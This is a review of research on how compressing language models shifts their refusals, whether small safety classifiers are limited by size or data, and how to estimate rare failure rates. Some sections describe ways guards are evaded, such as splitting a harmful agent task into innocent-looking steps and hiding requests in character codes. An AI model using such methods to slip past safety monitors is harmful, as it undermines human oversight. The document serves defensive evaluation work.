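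Harmful output became more common in the 4-bit copy of one model and less common in that of another. When the experimenter wrote the start of the reply, the share of harmful continuations from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with disguised harmful requests fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Neither model changed significantly in the other setting, and Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either. The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it probably didn't get better at recognising harm.

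Kaya then made artificial versions of each model with errors of a known size and pattern. If W is the original weights and E is the real rounding error, then

new weights = W + a · E

Setting a = 1 gives the 4-bit build. In the earlier quantization example, a weight of 0.337 became 0.3, so E was −0.037. Setting a = −1 reverses the sign of the error, so the weight becomes 0.374. With a = 0.5 it becomes 0.3185, and with a = 2 it becomes 0.263. Kaya also made six versions with matched random errors, three by shuffling the real errors among nearby weights and three by adding random noise of the same overall size. The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

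| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error, doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error, mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

The random errors shifted the model's refusals by close to zero on average, so disturbing a model does not always push its refusals in the direction that the real error did. Scaling the real error scaled the shift, and mirroring it seemed to reverse the shift, although neither mirrored result was significant by itself. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular errors in the build.

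It is less clear that real rounding affects refusals more than random errors of the same size. One random error moved Llama's refusals by 7.3 points, and the three shuffled errors averaged −4.8, nearly half the real shift. The real shift was about 1.8 standard deviations from the average of the six random errors for Llama and about 2.8 for Qwen. With so few random errors to compare against, the real shift could be one more draw from a wide range. Either way, a developer can't tell from the number of bits which way a build's refusals will shift.

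Other methods with about the same number of bits gave different results. AWQ raised Qwen's harmful compliance by 4.8 points but hardly changed Llama's. The common 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change harmful compliance in either model. In Kadadekar's audit, too, refusal rates as scored by the judge changed by no more than 2.7 points in any Q4_K_M build.

The two studies' results differ for Llama 3.2 3B in other formats. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy refused 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with disguised requests 5.2 points less often. The studies used different software and different requests, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, knowing that someone used GPTQ on a particular model is evidently not enough to predict how its refusals changed.

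Kaya's results also bear on quality, measured as the probability each build assigned to the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Of the three models, Llama lost the least on this measure but had the largest shift in compliance. With the halved error, the probability per token fell by only about 0.5%, probably too little for a quality check to detect, yet compliance with harmful requests fell by 5.8 points. The model became more cautious, so this isn't a hidden danger in Kadadekar's sense, but it shows that refusals can change while quality barely changes.

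The sizes of Kaya's shifts are uncertain. Only the author labelled replies by hand, and Qwen's shift was 19.4 points (range 6 to 33) using those labels, compared with 6.2 points using the automatic judge. Each model also gave only its most likely reply to each prompt, whereas chat products usually add some randomness.

### How churn can mislead an audit

When Kaya started the replies, the verdict on 104 of 562 requests differed between Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy. Fifty-two changed in each direction, so the overall rate of harmful replies stayed the same. An audit that counted these changes would report that quantization had altered 18.5% of the verdicts.

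An audit that tested only requests the original had handled safely would be even more misleading. The 4-bit copy gave harmful replies to 52 of these 390 requests. Compliance would appear to rise from 0% to 13%, because the audit would omit every request on which the copy could have improved. To avoid this, an auditor has to run both models on every request.

Much of this churn occurs without compression. When Kaya let the models choose their words with some randomness, two runs of the uncompressed Llama differed on 18.9% of verdicts, and a run of the original differed from a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit quantization method, answers also depended on which questions were processed together. In six models, regrouping the questions changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization had. An audit therefore needs a baseline for churn,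 such as an 8-bit copy or a second run of the original.

### Removing layers and retraining

Removing whole layers usually does more damage than rounding, and quality suffers along with safety. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* reports experiments on four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. With between an eighth and a quarter of their layers removed, the models refused 29–51% of unsafe prompts, down from 66–97%, and lost at least 93% of their scores on maths problems and on calling software tools. Any developer who tested those skills would have noticed the damage.

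Fine-tuning makes the damage harder to see. After fine-tuning on equal amounts of six kinds of data, including safety examples, a combined safety score recovered to 96–104% of its original value, while maths recovered to only 15–38%. Anyone judging safety by quality in this case would have wrongly concluded that safety was still damaged.

The combined score is itself unreliable because it averages the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers. The original Qwen model scored (97 + 49) / 2 = 73, and the copy retrained without safety examples scored (50 + 94) / 2 = 72. Refusals of unsafe prompts almost halved, but the score fell by only 1 point because the retrained copy answered almost twice as many harmless prompts.

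More fine-tuning does not necessarily stop a model from refusing harmless prompts. Qwen still refused 52% of them after fine-tuning on about four and a half times as much of the evenly mixed data, compared with 59% after the shorter run. The researchers counted refusals by matching phrases and did not check whether the other replies were harmful, so some of the replies that replaced refusals in the pruned models may have been nonsense.

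### Compressed vision-language models

Nonsense replies can make a damaged model look safer. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted these replies separately in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*. They tested a 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on harmful requests combining text and pictures, and used another language model to sort the replies.

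| LLaVA 13B | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Pruning half the weights nearly halved the share of coherent refusals. An audit that counted only harmful answers would still rate the pruned model as safer than the original, because it had become incoherent on more than a fifth of requests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports an extreme case in which a copy of Gemma 7B, quantized with SmoothQuant, gave no unsafe replies because 99.8% of its replies were invalid.

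The loss at 4 bits was only about 5 points, and some of it could be due to chance, since the test had 420 requests. The original LLaVA also complied with most harmful requests, so it had fewer refusals to lose than a model that refuses them more often.

Quality also fell, at least in a smaller LLaVA model with 7 billion weights. Pruning half the weights in its image-processing parts lowered accuracy on three sets of questions about images by 6 to 8 points, and 4-bit storage lowered it by 2 to 3. Elluru and colleagues measured quality and refusals on different models, so their results can't show whether a quality check would have detected the loss of refusals.

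In the larger model, pruning the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal left a coherent refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after pruning random sets of the same size. Refusal seems to depend on many parts of the model, so a developer who protects only a few of them may not preserve it.

### What the EU code requires of a compressed release

The main rules that might apply to such releases are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before a provider puts a model on the market, and again under certain conditions. In between, the provider carries out lighter evaluations at trigger points that it defines itself. The code's examples of what to base these points on include time, computing power, stage of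 development and user access, but not compression.

A provider also doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. If good benchmark scores show that a compressed copy kept its safety behaviour, the original's assessment may still apply. If they don't, the provider needs to test the copy's refusals again. The audits disagree about whether the scores show this, and the rule doesn't settle it. The code does call for a review of the provider's safety framework when its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, much less effective, and a measured loss of refusals could be grounds for that review.

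An exemption from independent outside evaluation may raise the same problem. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can claim the exemption by showing, partly through comparable benchmark performance, that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exception to the duty to publish summaries. If a provider claimed the exemption for a compressed copy and relied on benchmarks of general ability, builds like Kadadekar's could pass.

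Most of the models in these audits are probably outside the chapter's scope. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Its commitments also don't apply to the third parties who make many of the 4-bit copies. The code encourages cooperation with companies that modify a model, but these third parties may never have had any contact with the model's developer.

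### What would settle the question for larger models

Kadadekar draws no conclusion about models with 13 or 70 billion weights, but the results give some reason to expect smaller drops in refusal there. AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal by 62 and 68 points respectively in the Llama model with 1 billion weights, by 23 and 21 points in the one with 3 billion, and by 16 and 12 points in Mistral 7B. Refusals might have wider margins in larger models. However, Mistral comes from a different family, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

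A convincing test would repeat the comparison on much larger models. It would need several builds for each method, because each build has its own rounding errors, and it should cover harmless requests, long conversations and languages other than English. People should label at least the replies on which the judge's verdict changed.

It would also need more requests. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

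requests = 7.8 × churn / shift²

With 10% churn, a test needs about 2,000 requests to reliably detect a 2-point shift. With 220 requests, as in Kadadekar's audit, the smallest shift it could reliably detect at the same churn would be about 6 points.

One large model that kept its quality but clearly lost refusals would show that the assumption can fail at that size too. Showing that the assumption is safe would take much more evidence. If 59 builds in a row kept their quality and none lost refusals, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of builds that keep their quality lose refusals. This holds only if the builds are independent, and several copies of the same model are not.

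Testing each build directly is likely to take less compute. Kadadekar's safety tests took about 35 hours of GPU time for all 51 combinations, plus 15 for the judge, while the quality tests took about 40. A developer with enough compute to check a build's quality can usually check its refusals as well.

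## Is size or training data the limit for small safety classifiers?

When a small classifier misses a kind of harm, its developer can switch to a larger model or collect more examples of that harm. The right choice depends on why the classifier fails. A network with too few weights can't represent the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, however many examples it trains on, while even a large network may never learn that difference from too few examples. Both problems look the same in a test because the classifier labels harmful inputs as safe in either case.

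Most of the evidence comes from guard models, which are classifiers that label chat requests or replies as safe or unsafe.

### Distilling Llama Guard for ordinary processors

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, distilled Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta with 8 billion weights, into students that run without a graphics card. The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts from public datasets as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm.

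The researchers deleted any training prompt that also appeared in the tests. They used the original benchmarks' labels for testing, because the teacher's labels would have measured fidelity to the teacher instead of accuracy. But they chose the teacher by comparing candidates on these same benchmarks, so the results may slightly favour it.

The table uses F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the model flags):

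F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Each score is an average over the seven categories, and each category counts equally.

| Model | Weights | F1, clean prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 500 million | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
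| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM student | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
| TextCNN student | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% |
| Word-count student | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

On adversarial prompts, the students with 22 million weights or more matched the teacher within the margin of error. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues claim the same for students about 2,000 times smaller than the teacher, but TextCNN, which is that small, did clearly worse. TextCNN also started from random weights, while the larger students were pretrained on large collections of text, so its size may not be the cause.

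The teacher did best on clean prompts. The best student on those prompts was a simple formula based on counts of words and letter sequences, not a neural network. It also flagged a quarter of harmless prompts.

On 600 harmless prompts, the Qwen student raised 23 false alarms and the teacher raised 29, a difference too small to mean much. Over the whole benchmark, the Qwen student caught 70.8% of harmful prompts, the teacher 73.6% and DistilBERT 77.1%. The models that caught more also raised more false alarms, so they may differ mainly in how readily they flag a prompt.

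### Results by category

| F1 on clean prompts | Teacher, 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen student | DistilBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
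| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

The two Llama Guard models' average scores differ by only about 0.01, but the smaller model is 0.165 worse on physical harm, which includes instructions for making weapons. Its better score on hate and defamation offsets most of that loss in the average.

Self-harm was the rarest category in training, with about 1,300 prompts. DistilBERT nearly matched the teacher on it, while the Qwen student did much worse despite having over seven times as many weights. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the test contains only 100 self-harm prompts.

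Every model, from the smallest networks to the teacher, had a recall of about 14% on harmful advice in the full benchmark. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition of the category, because harmful advice often reads like ordinary advice or like the illegal act it concerns. However, the students learned from the teacher's labels, including its mistakes, so their low recall doesn't show whether a small model could learn the category from correct labels.

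False alarms are available only for the 600 harmless prompts as a whole, so a category that causes most of them could go unnoticed.

How training weights the examples also matters. The researchers gave rare categories extra weight in the loss, which is simpler than training for the worst class. The weight was the square root of the ratio of prompts outside the category to prompts inside it, capped at 12. A category with 1,300 of 97,000 prompts gets a weight of about 8.6. Removing this weighting from TextCNN lowered its F1 on self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196 and its recall over all harmful prompts from 48.7% to 26.0%. The network size and the examples stayed the same, so neither caused the drop.

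Adding 22,332 prompts that the researchers had set aside because of their licences raised TextCNN's self-harm score to 0.645. This result came from one training run, and TextCNN's average F1 differed by about 0.03 between this experiment and the main results. Compressing the Qwen student into an 8-bit build for ordinary processors lowered its average F1 on clean prompts from 0.503 to 0.467.

### Agent tasks that large and small guards both miss

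*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a data limit. It presents 2,653 harmful tasks for computer-use agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files. Each task divides a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate on their own. For example, an agent might copy a settings file into a debugging log and then upload the log, which leaks the passwords in the file.

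Guard models read descriptions of each task's steps, and none flagged more than 5% of tasks from the first step alone. From all the steps, Qwen3Guard flagged 16.59% of tasks with 0.6 billion weights, 15.30% with 4 billion and 16.21% with 8 billion. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 27.03%.

The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than one with a thirteenth as many weights, so size is probably not the only limit. Feng and colleagues suggest that the training data are the bottleneck. Guards trained mostly on single harmful requests would have had little chance to learn how harmless-looking steps add up to harm. Llama Guard's higher rate fits this explanation, since the model is about as large as the biggest Qwen3Guard but was trained differently.

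The result doesn't prove it, because nobody retrained the guards on tasks of this kind to see whether they improved. The guards also received only descriptions of the steps, not what the agent did, so some tasks may not have contained enough information for any guard to classify them correctly. Because the guards were scored only on harmful tasks, the scores can't rule out that Llama Guard may flag more of everything, including harmless tasks.

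*HINTBench* (2026) shows that recall alone can be misleading. On records of agents at work, three general guards with 8 or 9 billion parameters caught between 0.25% and 10.5% of the unsafe ones. Two AgentDoG guards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught 91–96%, but they also flagged 86–93% of the safe ones, so they did about as well as a guard that flags nine in ten records at random.

### Other comparisons by size

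Published comparisons give mixed results on whether larger guards perform better. *TRACE* (2026) found that larger models in the same family were consistently better at judging the output of reasoning models. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 59.9% accuracy for Llama Guard 3 1B and 48.4% for the 8B version. Google's ShieldGemma 9B also did worse than the 2B version. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that smaller guards were not always worse across different kinds of risk, and *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) found that a 3B model beat an 8B model in one category.

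Two guards of different sizes may also differ in their training, so studies that hold one factor fixed are helpful. *ExpGuard* (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same data. The largest, with 14 billion weights, had the best average F1, 88.9%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, beat larger guards from other developers on a specialist-subject test that resembled its training data. Of two guards in *TRACE* built on the same 8-billion-weight base model, the one with more training data did better.

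More examples don't always help, though. *Libra* (2025), which describes a guard for Chinese text, reports that accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.5% as synthetic training data grew exponentially. *PSRT* (2025) found that 2,500 to 5,000 examples were enough for its method and that 40,000 brought no significant improvement. These results are compatible if extra examples help mainly when they cover something new.

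### Writing the missing examples

Real examples of rare harms are hard to collect, so developers often have language models write them. An early method came from Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, who distilled Llama Guard 3 8B into DeBERTa, a text classifier with 435 million weights:

1. A small chat model writes 100,000 harmful requests. The researchers supply a cooperative opening for its reply, because otherwise it usually refuses.
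2. One language model writes a refusal of each request, and another writes a harmful answer.
3. The teacher labels each request with the refusal, with the harmful answer and with no reply.
4. The student trains on these examples and on an existing dataset, WildGuardMix.

Automatic clustering found 65 groups of requests in the original data and 332 after the additions. Lee and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average over four tests rose from 0.796 to 0.836.

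Nearly all the gain came from two tests that contain only requests, where the scores rose from 0.787 to 0.879 and from 0.684 to 0.755. The score fell slightly on the WildGuardMix test, which resembles the original training data. The synthetic examples seem to have helped most on tests that the original data represented poorly.

Size also mattered. With the synthetic examples, DeBERTa students scored 0.759 at 71 million weights, 0.795 at 142 million, 0.809 at 184 million and 0.836 at 435 million. The 142-million-weight student did about as well as the largest one trained without those examples. But the number of weights is a poor measure of what a model can learn, since a Qwen2 student with 494 million weights scored only 0.706.

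Lee and colleagues also tried an attack that hides requests in numeric character codes. Both teacher and student initially scored below 0.5. After further training that included 25 encoded examples, the student scored above 0.9, while the much larger teacher still performed poorly. The student had enough capacity to detect this attack, but since all 25 examples were harmful, it may have learned to flag the encoding rather than the harm.

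Newer methods are meant to prevent such shortcuts and cover more risks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 language models to write pairs of similar examples, one risky and one harmless. *BraveGuard* (2026) creates 243 to 276 tasks for computer-use agents in each of 28 risk categories, so that no category is rare in training. Researchers could test guards trained on such tasks on *AgentHazard* to see whether the missing examples were the problem.

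### A guard small enough for a phone

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, combined several methods to shrink a guard model from 2.8 GB to 0.44 GB. They removed 4 of its 16 layers and about a fifth of the neurons in the middle of each remaining layer. They trained it with its weights rounded to 4 bits and distilled a guard with 8 billion weights into it. They cut its output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a guard needs.

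Compared with the ordinary 1-billion-weight guard, F1 in English rose from 0.899 to 0.904. In French, F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.873 and false alarms rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. In German, false alarms rose from 6% to 13.5%. The average F1 over all nine languages fell by less than 0.01, so the average alone would not have revealed the larger drop in French.

The paper claims that the compressed guard has better F1 and fewer false alarms in five of the eight other languages, but its table shows equal or better F1 in four and fewer false alarms in none. It gives no results by kind of harm, so performance on one kind could have fallen as much as it did in French.

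### SIREN and the model underneath it

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a guard that reads the internal activations of a general-purpose language model. SIREN trains a linear probe on each layer's activations, averaged over the text. A penalty on large weights pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero, and SIREN keeps the neurons with the largest weights. It then trains a small network on the selected neurons from all layers, giving more influence to layers whose probes did well.

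| Base model | Average F1, SIREN | Average F1, guard model built on the same base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 85.7% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.3% | 77.0% |

A much larger base model improved SIREN by only about one point, which suggests that even the small base models contain most of the information these tests require. SIREN's lead over the guards may come partly from training on examples from the same seven datasets used in the tests, but it also beat the guards on a dataset it had not trained on. All these tests measure only whether a classifier labels text correctly as harmful or harmless, so they can't reveal a category of harm that it detects poorly.

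SIREN trains only 14 million weights for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, but the whole Qwen model must process every input before SIREN can read its activations. At 16 bits per weight, SIREN's own weights take up about 28 MB and the base model about 8 GB. If the base model is already running as the chatbot, SIREN adds little memory and computation, like the probes used in cascades. It can't run on a phone that has no room for the base model.

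### Varying size and data separately

To separate the effects of model size and training data, researchers would need to train small and large models, each once with few examples of a rare harm and once with many. The recall figures below are invented.

| What limits the classifier | Small model, few examples | Small model, many examples | Large model, few examples | Large model, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
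| Only data | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Only size | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

If guards of every size were trained on few multi-step tasks, *AgentHazard* compares only the two conditions with few examples. Similar results for small and large models are evidence against size being the only limit, but they fit both of the other rows. If both limits apply, a developer who trains a small model on thousands of examples will see no improvement.

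An experiment to test this would use several sizes of model from one family, all with the same earlier training. Researchers would train each size on, for example, 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 rare examples, adding common examples to keep the total the same. People would label the rare examples so that the models don't learn a teacher model's mistakes. The researchers would repeat each combination of model size and number of rare examples several times, and set every model's threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

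The test should use many prompts from a different source than the training examples. The margin of error on recall is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 prompts, but about 11 with the 76 harmful-advice prompts in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' clean test.

Lee and colleagues came close to this design by training four sizes of DeBERTa with and without synthetic examples. The synthetic examples raised scores at every size, but those scores were averaged over all kinds of harm, so they don't show whether the models got better at detecting the rare ones.

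A developer with only one small model can start by testing it on its training examples. If it misses rare harms it was trained on, it may need more weights or a loss that counts those harms more heavily. If it recognises those examples but misses new ones of the same kind, more varied training examples are a better first step.

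## Can tests find the rare failures of a simplified model?

Even after a developer gives a small model more weights or more examples, someone has to check how often it fails. If failures are rare, a test may well reveal none. How informative that result is depends on how many inputs the test covered and how the developer chose them.

### How many tests a clean record takes

Suppose a build fails on a share p of inputs, and a developer tests it on n independent inputs from normal use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

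(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If 300 tests produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure.

Published safety tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1 in 930.

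To pass reliably, a build also has to fail much less often than the limit allows. The table shows what happens if the developer decides in advance to tolerate a few failures.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to put the rate below 1 in 100,000 | Chance that a build with a rate of 1 in 500,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 75% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 93% |

Running this many tests is easier with a simplified model than with a large one. A small classifier that handles 1,000 inputs a second gets through 300,000 in five minutes. Collecting that many realistic inputs and deciding the right answers is harder. The original model can supply the answers, with people checking only the inputs on which the two models disagree, but this will not reveal failures that both models share.

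The tests also have to be independent. For a policy, a whole run counts as one test, because successive states in a run are too similar to count separately. For a classifier, 300 rewordings of 10 harmful requests may count as only 10 tests. If every wording of a request gets the same result, finding no failures puts the failure rate only below 26%, not below 1%.

### Telling two failure rates apart

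It takes a similar number of tests to show that a build fails more often than the original. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁ · (1 − p₁) + p₂ · (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tests, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. If the original fails on 1 input in 10,000 and the build on 2, this gives 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 tests per model. We would then expect about 24 failures from the original and 47 from the build.

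The formula assumes that each model is tested on different inputs. Testing both on the same inputs can require fewer, according to the earlier formula for paired tests. If the simplified model repeats all the original's failures and adds as many new ones, about 78,000 inputs are enough. If the two models never fail on the same input, pairing doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed.

### What a set of critical cases adds

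Suppose 1 input in 10,000 requires an evasive turn. A developer collects 300 such inputs, and the simplified model turns correctly on all of them. By the rule of three, it probably fails on less than 1% of such inputs. If so, missed turns affect less than 0.0001 × 0.01 of all inputs, or 1 in a million.

Random testing would need 3 million inputs to give the same assurance, and only about 300 of them would require a turn. The critical set omits the rest, which provide no information about turning.

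This works only if the set represents the class. Suppose one emergency in ten happens in heavy rain, and the set contains none of those. A build that fails in every rainy emergency would still pass the test. It would fail on 10% of the class, or 1 in 100,000 of all inputs, which is ten times the supposed limit.

A limit of 1 in a million still allows one missed turn in every 100 emergencies. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 emergencies requires testing 3,000 critical cases.

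### Building the set

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards to the conditions that could cause it. For example, a car might hit a pedestrian because darkness, a parked van, a wet road, a dirty camera or a wrong speed estimate made it brake too late. Three levels for each of these five conditions give 243 combinations, and the developer can create test cases for each one. To estimate a failure rate for the whole class, the developer weights each combination's failure rate by how often that combination occurs. The analysis misses any danger that nobody thinks of.

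Comparing the simplified model with the original can reveal some of its rare failures. The developer runs both on a large pool of unlabelled inputs and collects those on which only the original acts safely. The simplified model fails on all of these because they were chosen for that, so its failure rate on them is uninformative. They are more useful for testing the next simplified version, since different compression methods tend to make errors on the same inputs.

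The developer can also search for failures by changing an input a little at a time and keeping changes that bring the build closer to a wrong action. A useful quantity to maximise is

original's margin for the safe action − build's margin for the safe action

This leads the search to inputs where the original is confident and the simplified model is not, rather than to faults they share. If the simplified model is a decision tree, its output changes in steps and has no useful gradient, so the search has to try random changes to the input instead.

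If the developer retrains the simplified model on cases it failed, those cases can no longer show whether it handles similar ones. The developer should therefore keep some of the test cases out of retraining.

### Importance sampling

A critical set gives a failure rate for one class. Importance sampling extends the idea to an estimate for all inputs. It draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

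estimated failure rate = (1 / n) · Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), summed over the failures

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in normal use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose half of 1,000 test inputs call for an evasive turn, compared with 1 in 10,000 in normal use. Each of these 500 inputs has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the build fails on 10 of them, the estimated failure rate in normal use is 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 in a million. Random testing would need about 5 million inputs to produce 10 failures.

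Now suppose the build also fails on 1 ordinary input in 100,000, for a reason nobody suspects. The true failure rate is then about 12 in a million. Only about 1 test in 200 would include such a failure among its 500 ordinary inputs. The other 199 would give an estimate of around 2 in a million, six times too low. In the test that does include one, the failure has a weight of about 2, so the estimate would jump to about 2,000 in a million.

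The method is correct on average, but almost every developer who used it here would wrongly find the model safer than it is. This is a particular risk with a simplified model, because a developer who chooses the extra inputs based on the original model's known weaknesses may rarely test the inputs where simplification created new ones.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages, each of which is fairly common. It needs a score that shows how close a run came to failing, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. It then works as follows:

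1. Run the build on random encounters and find the distance that separates the closest tenth from the rest.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the closest tenth until there are as many encounters as before.
3. Change each copy slightly at random, in proportion to how often such encounters occur, and reject any change that takes it back above the threshold distance.
4. Find the closest tenth of the new encounters, and repeat until the threshold is a collision.

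If this takes five levels, the estimated collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an estimate takes roughly 100,000 samples, with 20,000 at each level. Direct sampling would need about 10 million samples for an error of 10%.

Small errors can compound across levels. If the estimate at each of five levels is 0.08 instead of the true 0.1, the final estimate is 3.3 in a million, about a third of the true rate of 10 in a million.

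Splitting also needs a score that guides the search towards the failure. In one collision that Bak and Tran found, the ACAS Xu networks steered an aircraft that was already clear back into the intruder's path. If most similar encounters end with the aircraft far apart, splitting may discard the whole group at the first level. For the same reason, it could easily miss a failure that simplification creates in a small, isolated region.

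A chat model has no obvious equivalent of distance, so Wang and colleagues learn the score from a network's activations on known failures and normal cases. They tested this on activations from Llama Guard 3 8B, estimating how often attackers would get unsafe replies from a chat model. The estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The failures' rarity was also partly artificial, because the researchers multiplied the success rate of real attacks by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000.

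Keeping the same calibration for a different style of attack raised the error to about 42%, and recalibrating lowered it to 2.9%. A developer who calibrates a score on the original model and reuses it for a simplified build may see a similar loss of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also prove, under an assumption about the sampling at each level, that the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being at least 20 times the true value. The theorem does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, which is the error that would let a dangerous build pass.

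### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up a benchmark for comparing such methods on text inputs. Wu and Hilton fed random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal characters, to language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely next token. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

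Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of each input token that, on average, pushed the model towards the target. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find tokens that work together. The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

Another method needed no examples of the rare output. It recorded the model's final activations on random inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion combinations, and counted how many would produce the target token. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than direct sampling.

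However, some methods in the comparison often estimated a rate of zero, which makes the chosen measure of error infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. This weakens the comparison, because a developer would not know those rates.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this with a measure that stays finite at zero. If r is the true rate and e the estimate, then

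loss = ∫ from r to e of (t − r) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when e is 0. The measure is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's best estimate minimises the expected loss. The value of α sets how heavily the measure penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives the same loss as one ten times too high. When α is 2, the low estimate gives 4.8 times the loss of the high one.

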